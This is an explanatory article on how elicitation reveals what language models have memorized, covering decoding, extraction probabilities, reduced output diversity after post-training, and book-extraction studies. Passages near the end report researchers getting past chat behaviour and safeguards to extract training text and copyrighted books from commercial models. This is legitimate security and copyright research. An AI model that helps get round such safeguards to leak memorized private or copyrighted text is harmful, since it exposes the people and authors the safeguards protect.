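# What language models can be made to produce and what they usually produce: does elicitation reveal latent knowledge?

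## What separates what a model has stored, what it can produce and what it usually produces?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In learning to predict, it learns grammar, facts about the world and the exact wording of some of its training texts. Only a small part of this appears in any one conversation. To find out what else a model has stored, people type the opening of a book and see whether the model continues it, ask the same question a thousand times, train the model a little further and ask again, or read values from inside the network. Elicitation is the name for such procedures, and latent knowledge is information in the model that its ordinary output does not show.

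What a model has stored, what it can produce and what it usually produces are different things, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. Eliciting information from a model, for example, only sometimes shows that the model had stored it. These differences have legal consequences. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a model containing a copy of a book, in the sense of copyright law, may infringe even if nobody ever asks it for the text. If the model holds only information that it can assemble into a copy when given certain prompts, the output may infringe, but the model itself probably does not.

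### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are usually about a word long. Tokens in other languages tend to be shorter, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 in a twelve-word German title. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. In a toy example with a four-word vocabulary, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The starting text is called the prompt. Models answer questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token, and after "Charles",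 "Darwin" is.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model may have hundreds of billions of weights, and they stay fixed while people use it. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes from the weights and the prompt, so they differ from one prompt to the next. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting changes the context and the activations but not the weights. A prompt therefore cannot add to what the model has stored, though it can put information into the context for the model to copy.

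Decoding is the process of choosing a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt gives the same text each time, barring small differences in hardware and software. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would follow "So long and thanks for" about one time in three. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the usual method, because greedy text is generic and repetitive.

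Most systems also adjust the sampling. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before a token is drawn. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 brings all four words close to one quarter. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens. These adjustments affect how much of the model's distribution users see, without changing the model's weights.

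### The probability of a whole passage

Since the model produces text one token at a time, the probability that it produces a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A passage's generation probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. The whole passage then has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and sampling at temperature 1 produces it about once in 194 tries. Greedy decoding produces it every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable one. Sampling at a lower temperature gives a rate in between. If a single rival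 token holds the remaining 0.1 at each step, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of each correct token to about 0.988 and that of the whole passage to about 54 percent. With the same weights and prompt, the success rate can therefore range from about 0.5 percent to 100 percent, depending on a decoding setting that doesn't change what the model has stored.

Half a percent is a very high probability for a passage of 50 tokens. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.1, still far better than chance among tens of thousands of candidates, the whole passage would have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and sampling would never produce it in practice.

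Greedy decoding can also err in the other direction, by missing text that a model can produce. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave the model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text and compared its output with the next 50. Greedy decoding reproduced 36 tokens correctly. At the next position the right token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the output never returned to the original text. If the right token had been chosen there, every later token of the true text would have ranked first. Sampling had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the full passage, or about once in six tries.

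Repeated tries make up for a low probability, up to a point. If one try succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the passage with 0.9 per token, 194 tries give a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and about 580 give a 95 percent chance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that these tries are unnecessary when the weights are public, because one can feed the whole passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the actual tokens.

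### Base models and post-trained models

How a model responds to a prompt depends on its stage of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. In an early example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model prompted to translate "The small dog" into French produced "The small dog crossed the road."

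Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and problems with answers that a program can check. This produces a post-trained model, the kind behind chat assistants. It answers questions where a base model might only add more questions, and it declines some requests, such as one for help getting someone's social security number. Unlike prompting, post-training changes the model's weights.

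Companies usually offer the post-trained model as part of a product. They put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's input, and they may filter the output. Lemley and Cooper note that such features can keep a product from returning text that the model has memorized. Most measurements of memorization exclude these layers. Cooper and colleagues, for instance, tested only models that continue text, because prompting with the first half of a passage suits such models better than it suits chatbots. Their figures therefore do not carry over directly to what users of chat products see.

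### One sentence from a novel

Cooper and colleagues illustrated their method with the well-known sentence near the end of *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". They applied the method to Meta's Llama 1 models, whose training data included the novel.

If a model has memorized the sentence, training has left a trace in the weights that is specific to the sentence's wording. This trace is not a file, and Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who build models typically cannot say what information a model retains or where. The trace does not have to come from the novel, because blogs and student essays often repeat the line and the training data probably contained many of those copies too.

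Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that a model produces the sentence by using the first 25 tokens as the prompt and computing the probability of the remaining 32. For the version of Llama 1 with 30 billion weights, it was 35.2 percent, an average of nearly 97 percent per token. The probabilities for the other Llama 1 models were lower, but all exceeded 0.1 percent, the researchers' minimum for counting a text as extracted. The 35.2 percent figure depends on the prompt and the decoding rule (sampling from the top 40 tokens at a temperature of 1). After an unrelated prompt, the same words would have a probability near zero, even though the weights would be unchanged.

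Output under elicitation is what the model produces when someone runs the prompt. Of the three sampled completions printed in the paper, one matches the novel word for word and the other two depart from it in places. An exact match has a probability of 35.2 percent, so it should come up about once in three tries on average. The sentence is therefore within the model's capability, meaning what it can produce under some stated elicitation. Because the elicitation is part of the claim, "Llama 1 can produce this sentence" is shorthand for "Llama 1 produces this sentence about a third of the time if someone types the first half".

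Default output is what a model produces under ordinary requests and settings, and few users type the first half of a passage. Default output shows the model's expression, as opposed to its capability. It has to be measured separately, because the 35.2 percent figure doesn't predict whether a student who asks for a summary of the novel will get the line about careless people. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) measured it for the chat assistants of that time by giving them everyday writing tasks and looking for passages in the answers that also occur word for word on the internet. The average share of such text ranged from around 7 percent for Gemini to over 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus, and it exceeded 27 percent for encyclopedia-style prompts. A few answers stood out for their very long matches. Work of this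 kind remains rare, and in 2026 Lemley and Cooper still described the frequency of unintended reproduction as poorly understood.

It is harder to tell whether a model has stored, can produce or usually produces a fact than a sentence. A sentence has one wording, so it has one generation probability for a given prompt and decoding rule. But a model can express the fact that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* in many wordings and in answer to many questions, so a low probability for one wording after one question is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

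### Errors in both directions

Elicitation produces output, but investigators usually want to make a claim about storage, such as that a particular book or fact is in the model's weights. They have to infer this from the output, and the inference can fail whether or not the elicitation succeeds.

A model can produce a text that it has not stored, most simply when the prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, ran such prompts on a post-trained model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 comparable passages from outside it. The model repeated both sets at the same rate. A test on the training passages alone would have shown a high success rate that could have been mistaken for memorization, when the model was copying from the prompt. This is clearly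 not a valid test of memory, but subtler prompts can also leak part of the answer, and a capable model can produce some short or formulaic texts without having stored them.

The opposite error is to conclude from a failed elicitation that the model has not stored the text. Sometimes the decoding rule causes the failure. Under top-k sampling with k set to 40, a passage has a probability of exactly zero if even one of its tokens ranks 41st or lower at its position, however probable the others are. More often, the passage's probability is far above chance but still too low for anyone to see the text. In the same 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues examined *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, testing overlapping stretches of 50 tokens, each after the 50 tokens that precede it. By their criterion, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the book, but only 12.3 percent of the book lay in stretches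 that would almost certainly come out word for word within 100,000 tries. The evidence that the model memorized the rest of the 68.5 percent is that it gives those stretches higher probabilities than it gives any of the prose in a later novel by the same author, which cannot have been in the training data.

The figure of 68.5 percent is a lower bound, because a stretch of text that fails the criterion may still be stored in the weights in a form that this kind of prompt does not bring out. Cooper and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from a failure. Their negative results apply only to one model, one way of prompting and one decoding rule, and a different prompt could overturn any of them.

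## Does absence from ordinary output show that learned content is being suppressed?

Some content that a model can produce on request almost never appears in its default output. Training may have suppressed this content, meaning that it lowered the probability of this content in particular. But the content may also be rare in the kind of text that the prompt calls for, or the model may produce a few outputs so often that less common ones almost never appear. We can't tell which explanation is right just by counting what is missing.

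### An experiment with stories and advice

In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) looked for "non-causal" solutions in the output of three chat models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro). In these solutions, divine intervention or unexplained coincidence solves a problem, or an obstacle vanishes for no reason. The study used ten scenarios, such as a conflict between people or a shortage of resources. Each had a fiction version, for example "Write a short story about a character who faces an unexpected challenge", and an advice version, such as a request for strategies to help someone meet a project deadline. Each model received the 20 prompts five times, which gave 300 outputs. None contained a non-causal solution, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 0 to 1.2 percent.

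In 90 separate trials, Shigemura asked the models directly for examples of such solutions. GPT-5.2 Instant supplied them in 25 of 30 trials, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26 and Gemini 3 Pro in 24. Shigemura concludes that the models have learned this content and that policies shaped by post-training suppress it.

The contrast shows a gap between what models can produce and what they usually produce. The requests for examples do little to show that suppression causes this gap, because they name the content. One asks for explanations "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence", so a model can answer by expanding on the prompt. Listing examples is also a different task from writing a story. A list shows that the model has information about miracles, as expected of a model trained on myths and novels, but not how readily it builds a plot around one. A request for a story with a supernatural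 ending would have been a closer comparison.

Half of the 300 outputs were advice, and human advisers also don't recommend miracles for problems such as missed deadlines, which leaves the 150 stories as possible evidence of suppression. Several of the scenarios include an ordinary solution in their definition, such as "Skill gap requiring learning or adaptation", although Shigemura describes them as neutral about the type of solution.

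### How much a count of zero can show

If each output had a 0.5 percent chance of containing a non-causal solution, there would be about a 22 percent chance (0.995³⁰⁰) that 300 independent outputs contained none. For the 150 stories alone, the chance would be 47 percent, and the confidence interval for their true rate would reach 2.4 percent. Shigemura did not measure the rate in comparable human stories, so a true rate of one or two percent could be far below the human rate or equal to it.

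Shigemura's outputs were not independent, either. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five short prompts, such as "Write a story", to four models 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51 percent contain a lighthouse, and 56 percent of those from Claude Haiku 4.5 are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Running a prompt again therefore adds less information than running a new one. Shigemura ran each of 60 combinations of prompt and model five times. If all five runs always ended the same way, the study would in effect have 60 observations. The confidence interval would then reach 6 percent, and a true rate of 0.5 percent would produce a count of zero 74 percent of the time. The real figures lie between these and the ones for independent outputs.

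The counting rule also favored a count of zero for non-causal solutions. Shigemura alone classified all the outputs, and counted a solution as causal if the story's own logic could supply a mechanism, which in a fantasy might include a spell or a god. This rule would be cautious in a study trying to show that non-causal solutions occur, but this study claims that they are absent.

Shigemura concedes that a single annotator may have been inconsistent, that web interfaces don't fix the model version, and that another definition or explicit permission to use the supernatural might change the result. Shigemura also acknowledges that the 90 elicitation trials were exploratory and tallied after the fact. The paper doesn't list two limitations that matter more for the claim of suppression: it gives no figure for how often such solutions occur in training text, and it makes no comparison with a base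 model.

### Whether output should match the training text

Shigemura presents the result as evidence against the "data-exhaustive assumption", the idea that content should appear in a model's output in proportion to its share of the training data. A limited version of this idea is reasonable for base models, because pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation follows a given context. But those frequencies vary with context, so a large amount of mythology in the training data is no reason to expect a model to mention miracles when it answers a question about deadlines.

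Hamilton and Mimno could compare output with training text because the Allen Institute for AI has published the training data of its model OLMo 3. They found that 88.3 percent of the generated stories contain at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias". "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 4 in the fiction part of the pretraining data and 53 in the post-training stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. The generated stories come from four models and the training data from only one of them, but the gap is too large for the words' frequency in output to be proportional to their frequency in training. The post-training stories also include a good deal of fan fiction and adult content, but OLMo 3 doesn't usually write adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training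 against such material pushes models toward harmless lighthouse stories, but they did not test this.

The closest thing to a human reference rate for plots comes from *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models a writing prompt derived from each of 10,272 published stories. The protagonist's choices drive the resolution in 69 percent of the AI stories and 46 percent of the human ones, and the AI stories have tighter chains of cause and effect. Shigemura's account would predict a difference in this direction. In the remaining stories, outside events partly or wholly drive the resolution. These events could include storms and wars as well as acts of gods, so the human rate of miracles is still unknown. Comparing models with people also cannot show whether post-training caused the difference.

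### Models before and after post-training

Comparing a post-trained model with its base model can test for an effect of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes this comparison for 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, sampling 16 outputs per prompt and measuring how much they differ in meaning. The final reasoning model kept 38 percent of the base model's variety, and the final assistant model kept 34 percent. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, without training on example responses or preference pairs, kept 93 percent. On story prompts, the effective number of different outputs among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97 percent of the time.

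Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83 percent of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38 percent remained on a set of programming problems. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied rather than too narrow, and that the direction of the error depends on the model and the dataset.

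Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told models to choose at random with stated probabilities, such as A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and measured how far the actual choices were from the target on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. In three model families, the base models had average errors of 0.19 to 0.20 and the post-trained models 0.34 to 0.54. In OLMo 2, the error rose with every stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. Additional training alone does not explain this, because a version of Qwen2.5 with more pretraining, much of it on code, did about as well as its base model. Each base model still failed on two of the five targets.

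Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the people who rate responses for post-training. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical text more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives it a higher probability. If post-training rewards this preference, then among equally good responses y to a prompt,

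P_post(y | prompt) ∝ P_base(y | prompt)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its base version. Whenever α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and probability shifts from improbable responses to probable ones.

This sharpening could produce a result like Shigemura's without suppressing miracles in particular. Suppose, for simplicity, that a base model ends every story in one of two ways, with the hero's own effort 95 percent of the time and with a lucky accident 5 percent of the time. With γ = 2, the probability of the accident falls to about 0.3 percent, and a set of 150 independent stories would contain no accidents about two times in three. The same would happen to any other ending that started at 5 percent.

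### Bringing variety back with a prompt

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks a model for several responses and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. Unlike Shigemura's requests for examples, the prompt does not name the missing content. When the researchers asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", the three responses they print all open with a woman named Elara vanishing. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories are about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

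In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also measured variety on a poetry task at successive stages of Tulu 3 70B's post-training. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 percent after training on example responses and to 10.8 percent after training on preference pairs, while with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at around 30 percent. The model could therefore still produce much of the variety missing from its default output.

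Later work questions how much the stated probabilities contribute. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), Verbalized Sampling did about as well as simply asking for a list of all the answers, or somewhat worse. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the published prompt produced only zero probabilities for 46 of 100 targets. The paper limits this finding to models of that size, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that larger models benefit more.

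Banning the most common output works less well. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied repeated character names in 44,782 stories from 20 models. When they banned the usual names, the models began to repeat other names. When they had the models write stories with blanks for the names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities, repetition fell by 89 percent on average. Jang and colleagues saw a similar shift with numbers. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent. If the other numbers had been missing only because 42 crowded them out, banning 42 should have brought back a wide range of them. The concentration on 37 suggests that the narrowing is general and not directed at particular content.

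Prompts do not restore all of the variety lost in post-training. Even with Verbalized Sampling, Tulu 3 kept only two thirds of its base model's variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) changes the weights instead, by putting some of the base model's layers back into the post-trained model. This increased variety while keeping answers accurate, and it added to the effect of Verbalized Sampling.

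### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

The probabilities that a model writes in Verbalized Sampling are output text and need not match the next-token probabilities that the network computes. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking the model in a prompt. To test grammar, for instance, one can feed in "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", or quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Across four experiments with six models of the time, direct measurement generally gave results as good as or better than prompting, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language does not prove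 that the model lacks the underlying knowledge.

This pattern only partly holds in newer models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models. Those with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when their probabilities were measured, while larger ones did better when asked. Agreement between the two methods was still low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model.

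Jang and colleagues found an especially wide gap in GPT-4o. The model described target distributions with an error of 0.03, but its error when choosing at random was at least 0.43 under every prompt they tried. Describing these targets took little more than repeating the instructions, but a harder test used 100 opinion-survey questions whose results were not in the prompt. On those questions, asking directly for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for simulating respondents one at a time. Sampling failed because the next-token probabilities were too concentrated. On some targets, the top choice was more than a million times as probable as the runner-up, so sampling many more times would hardly have helped.

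Measured probabilities can also show where the narrowing happens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, calculated the effective number of plausible next tokens in base and post-trained models. Post-training reduced this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. Giving a base model a short assistant-style opening also narrowed its later output. They infer that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains.

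The same kind of measurement could test Shigemura's hypothesis. Researchers could take unfinished stories, write several endings for each and compute each ending's probability under a base model and its post-trained version. If post-training only narrows output in general, the probability of supernatural endings should fall about as much as that of other endings that were equally improbable under the base model. A clearly larger drop for the supernatural endings would be evidence of suppression. Outsiders cannot run this test on Shigemura's three models, whose weights are not public, but they could run it on OLMo 3 and also count how often such endings occur in its training data.

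## How much training text can be drawn out of a model word for word?

Memorized text is easier to measure than most other content because a program can compare a model's output with the training passage token by token. A kind of plot, for example, has no fixed wording, so someone has to judge whether a story contains it. Researchers still get very different results for the same model, depending on how they prompt it, how many tries they allow and how close a match they require.

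### Completing a passage from its opening

The most common measure is discoverable extraction. A researcher gives the model the first part of a passage from the training data (the prefix) and lets it continue by greedy decoding. Extraction succeeds if the output exactly matches the rest of the passage (the suffix). Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, note that the field has no universally accepted definition of memorization, but that most researchers use a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each (about 38 words of English prose).

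In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues used this measure to find out what makes extraction more likely. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion weights on passages from the models' training data, a public 825-gigabyte collection called The Pile. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages extracted by 19 percentage points. Passages that occur many times in the training data came out more often than rare ones. The largest model completed 33 percent of the passages after a 50-token prefix and 65 percent after a 450-token prefix. Carlini and colleagues use the term "discoverability phenomenon" for the fact that some memorized text comes out only after a long prompt.

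The figures of 33 and 65 percent come from a test set that the researchers had filled with far more repeated passages than a random sample would contain, so that they could study repetition. For The Pile as a whole, they estimated that the same model had memorized at least 1 percent.

### Extraction without the training text

Someone trying to recover private data from a model usually doesn't have the training text, so they have to find prompts that work and then recognize training text in the output. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that this was possible with OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, even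 though that text appeared in only one training document.

Checking by hand limited that count. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check with a searchable index of the training data. They prompted nine open models with short random snippets of Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. Each model's output contained about 365,000 to 2.9 million distinct 50-token sequences from its training data.

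Nasr and colleagues also compared extraction with and without the passages' true prefixes on the 6-billion-weight GPT-Neo model. Of the 5,010 passages that the model completed from their true prefixes, 1,799 (a little over a third) also came out without them. Another 618 came out only without them. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the earlier test with true prefixes missed these because it used greedy decoding, which can fail on a passage that sampling would produce.

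Chat training hides much of what a model has memorized. Only 0.02 percent of the tokens produced by gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, belonged to 50-token sequences that also occurred in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The figure was 0.85 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which the researchers presumed to be a comparable model. Part of the reason is that the chat format makes the model start a fresh reply instead of continuing the user's text. The model may also decline to continue. But the memorized text was still in the weights. Once the researchers found a way around the chat behavior, the model produced training text about 150 times as often, and $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages.

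### From one try to many

Greedy decoding gives a yes or a no for each passage. Hayes and colleagues proposed probabilistic extraction, which uses the passage's generation probability instead. With p as that probability, the formula for at least one success in n tries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the number of tries needed to reach a chosen chance of success c:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p), rounded up

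If a model has a 16.2 percent chance of producing a passage on each try, it takes 17 tries to have a 95 percent chance of extracting the passage at least once. It takes 299 tries if the chance is 1 percent, 2,995 if it is 0.1 percent, and about 3 million if it is one in a million. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed success rates matched the calculated ones.

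Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how many tries are too many, because the answer depends on the text. A thief looking for a credit card number can test each candidate, so one success in thousands of tries may be worth the effort, but nobody would make that many tries to get a stock phrase. The number of users also matters. If a million people each entered the right prefix once, a passage with a probability of 0.1 percent would appear about a thousand times.

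### Allowing small differences

A test for exact matches misses a copy that differs from the original by a single comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, which the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 1 has a 14.3 percent probability of producing word for word. Greedy decoding produces nearly the same text, but not an exact match. The researchers count a continuation as near-verbatim if inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens turns it into the original. By this standard, the model reproduces the passage at least 71.6 percent of the time.

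Computing such a figure exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every near-verbatim version, and there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in only one or two tokens. Almost all are very improbable, so Cooper and colleagues look only for the probable ones. They use beam search, a decoding method that extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones (here 20) at each step. The total probability of the near-verbatim versions found this way is a lower bound, since any missed versions would add to it.

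They applied four measures to one model, OLMo 2 32B, and the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The share of passages extracted was:

| | Exact match | At most five token changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, although the weights and the passages are the same. The gap between the measures grows with model size, so exact matching understates the difference in memorization between large and small models. In Llama 2's 7-billion-weight version, 76 passages from *The Great Gatsby* met the 0.1 percent threshold only when small differences were allowed. In the 70-billion-weight version, 1,606 did, and for 1,289 of those the exact wording had a probability of zero under the decoding rule. The differences were typically in spelling, punctuation and the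 spacing around dashes. The models may have learned from several editions of the novel.

### Two hundred books in 14 open models

Most studies report an average over random passages, but copyright disputes concern particular works. Cooper and colleagues therefore measured memorization in open-weight models one book at a time. They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers, including Meta, used as training data. They drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 models on each book with a sliding window.

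The window covers 100 tokens. The researchers use the first 50 as the prompt and compute the probability that the model will produce the next 50 exactly. If that probability is at least 0.1 percent, they count those 50 tokens as extracted. They then move the window ten characters forward and repeat the test, which yields about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The overlap matters because nobody outside the companies knows how the developers divided the books for training, and a passage may come out from one starting point but not from another. The final measure, coverage, is the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extracted 50-token passage.

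Llama 3.1 70B had higher coverage on more of the books than any other model, although the results for Llama 3 70B were similar. Its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3 percent. It had also memorized all of Orwell's *1984*, apart from a foreword and an appendix in that edition, and about half of *The Alchemist*. Even this model's coverage of most books was below 2 percent, although it exceeded 10 percent for many. The model had memorized several books in full even though its average extraction rate over random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6 percent.

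Coverage falls as the required probability rises, and how fast it falls depends on the model and the book. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta:

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
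| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had both books in their training data. For 43 percent of *Harry Potter*, someone who typed the preceding 50 tokens into Llama 3.1 70B would get the next 50 verbatim at least half the time. This would almost never happen with *Sandman Slim*.

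Longer prompts raised some of these results considerably. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. The gains were smaller for other books. The model did not reproduce long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* at any prefix length, which is better evidence that it hasn't memorized them than a single failure at 50 tokens would be.

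High coverage doesn't mean that a user could get the book out of the model, because the sliding window supplies the true text again at every step and the user would need to have much of the book already. In a separate test of whether Llama 3.1 70B could produce *Harry Potter* in a single run, Cooper and colleagues gave it the first few words of the first chapter and let it continue from its own output with beam search. They added only numbered chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped. The model produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the other books they tested.

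### Thirteen books in four commercial models

Commercial chat products are harder to test because outsiders can't see the probabilities, have little control over decoding and run into safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The researchers tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States. The only text they supplied from each book was a short piece of its opening. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue, and sometimes bypassed safeguards.

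An exact match is too strict a test for a whole book, because one skipped line would break the match. Ahmed and colleagues instead measure near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that appear in the output in long, closely matching blocks. A program first finds stretches of identical words that occur in the same order in both texts. It joins stretches separated by no more than two words and discards any block shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards those shorter than 100 words. The words in the gaps don't count. If a 100,000-word novel had 5,000 words in the surviving blocks, its near-verbatim recall would be 5 percent. The 100-word minimum helps exclude chance resemblances, but it also excludes some shorter passages that the model has memorized.

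Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8 percent, Grok 3 70.3 percent and GPT-4.1 4.0 percent, which is still about 3,200 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most experiments yielded 10 percent or less, and none of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*. The researchers had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, and they mainly report the best run for each model and book. A random selection of books would probably have given much lower figures.

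Ahmed and colleagues reject reading these results as a ranking of the models, since they used different settings for each one and tuned them to extract as much as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result for *Harry Potter* varied a great deal with the settings that discourage repetition. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0 percent reflects when it refuses more than what it has memorized. A more intensive procedure, which supplied more of the books' own text, extracted more from GPT-4.1.

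Recall can also be zero even when the output is plainly related to the book. GPT-4.1 produced no matching block for *A Game of Thrones*, but its text used the novel's characters and retold events from the opening in different words. This is evidence that the model has information about the novel, but not that it has memorized the wording.

### What a single percentage leaves out

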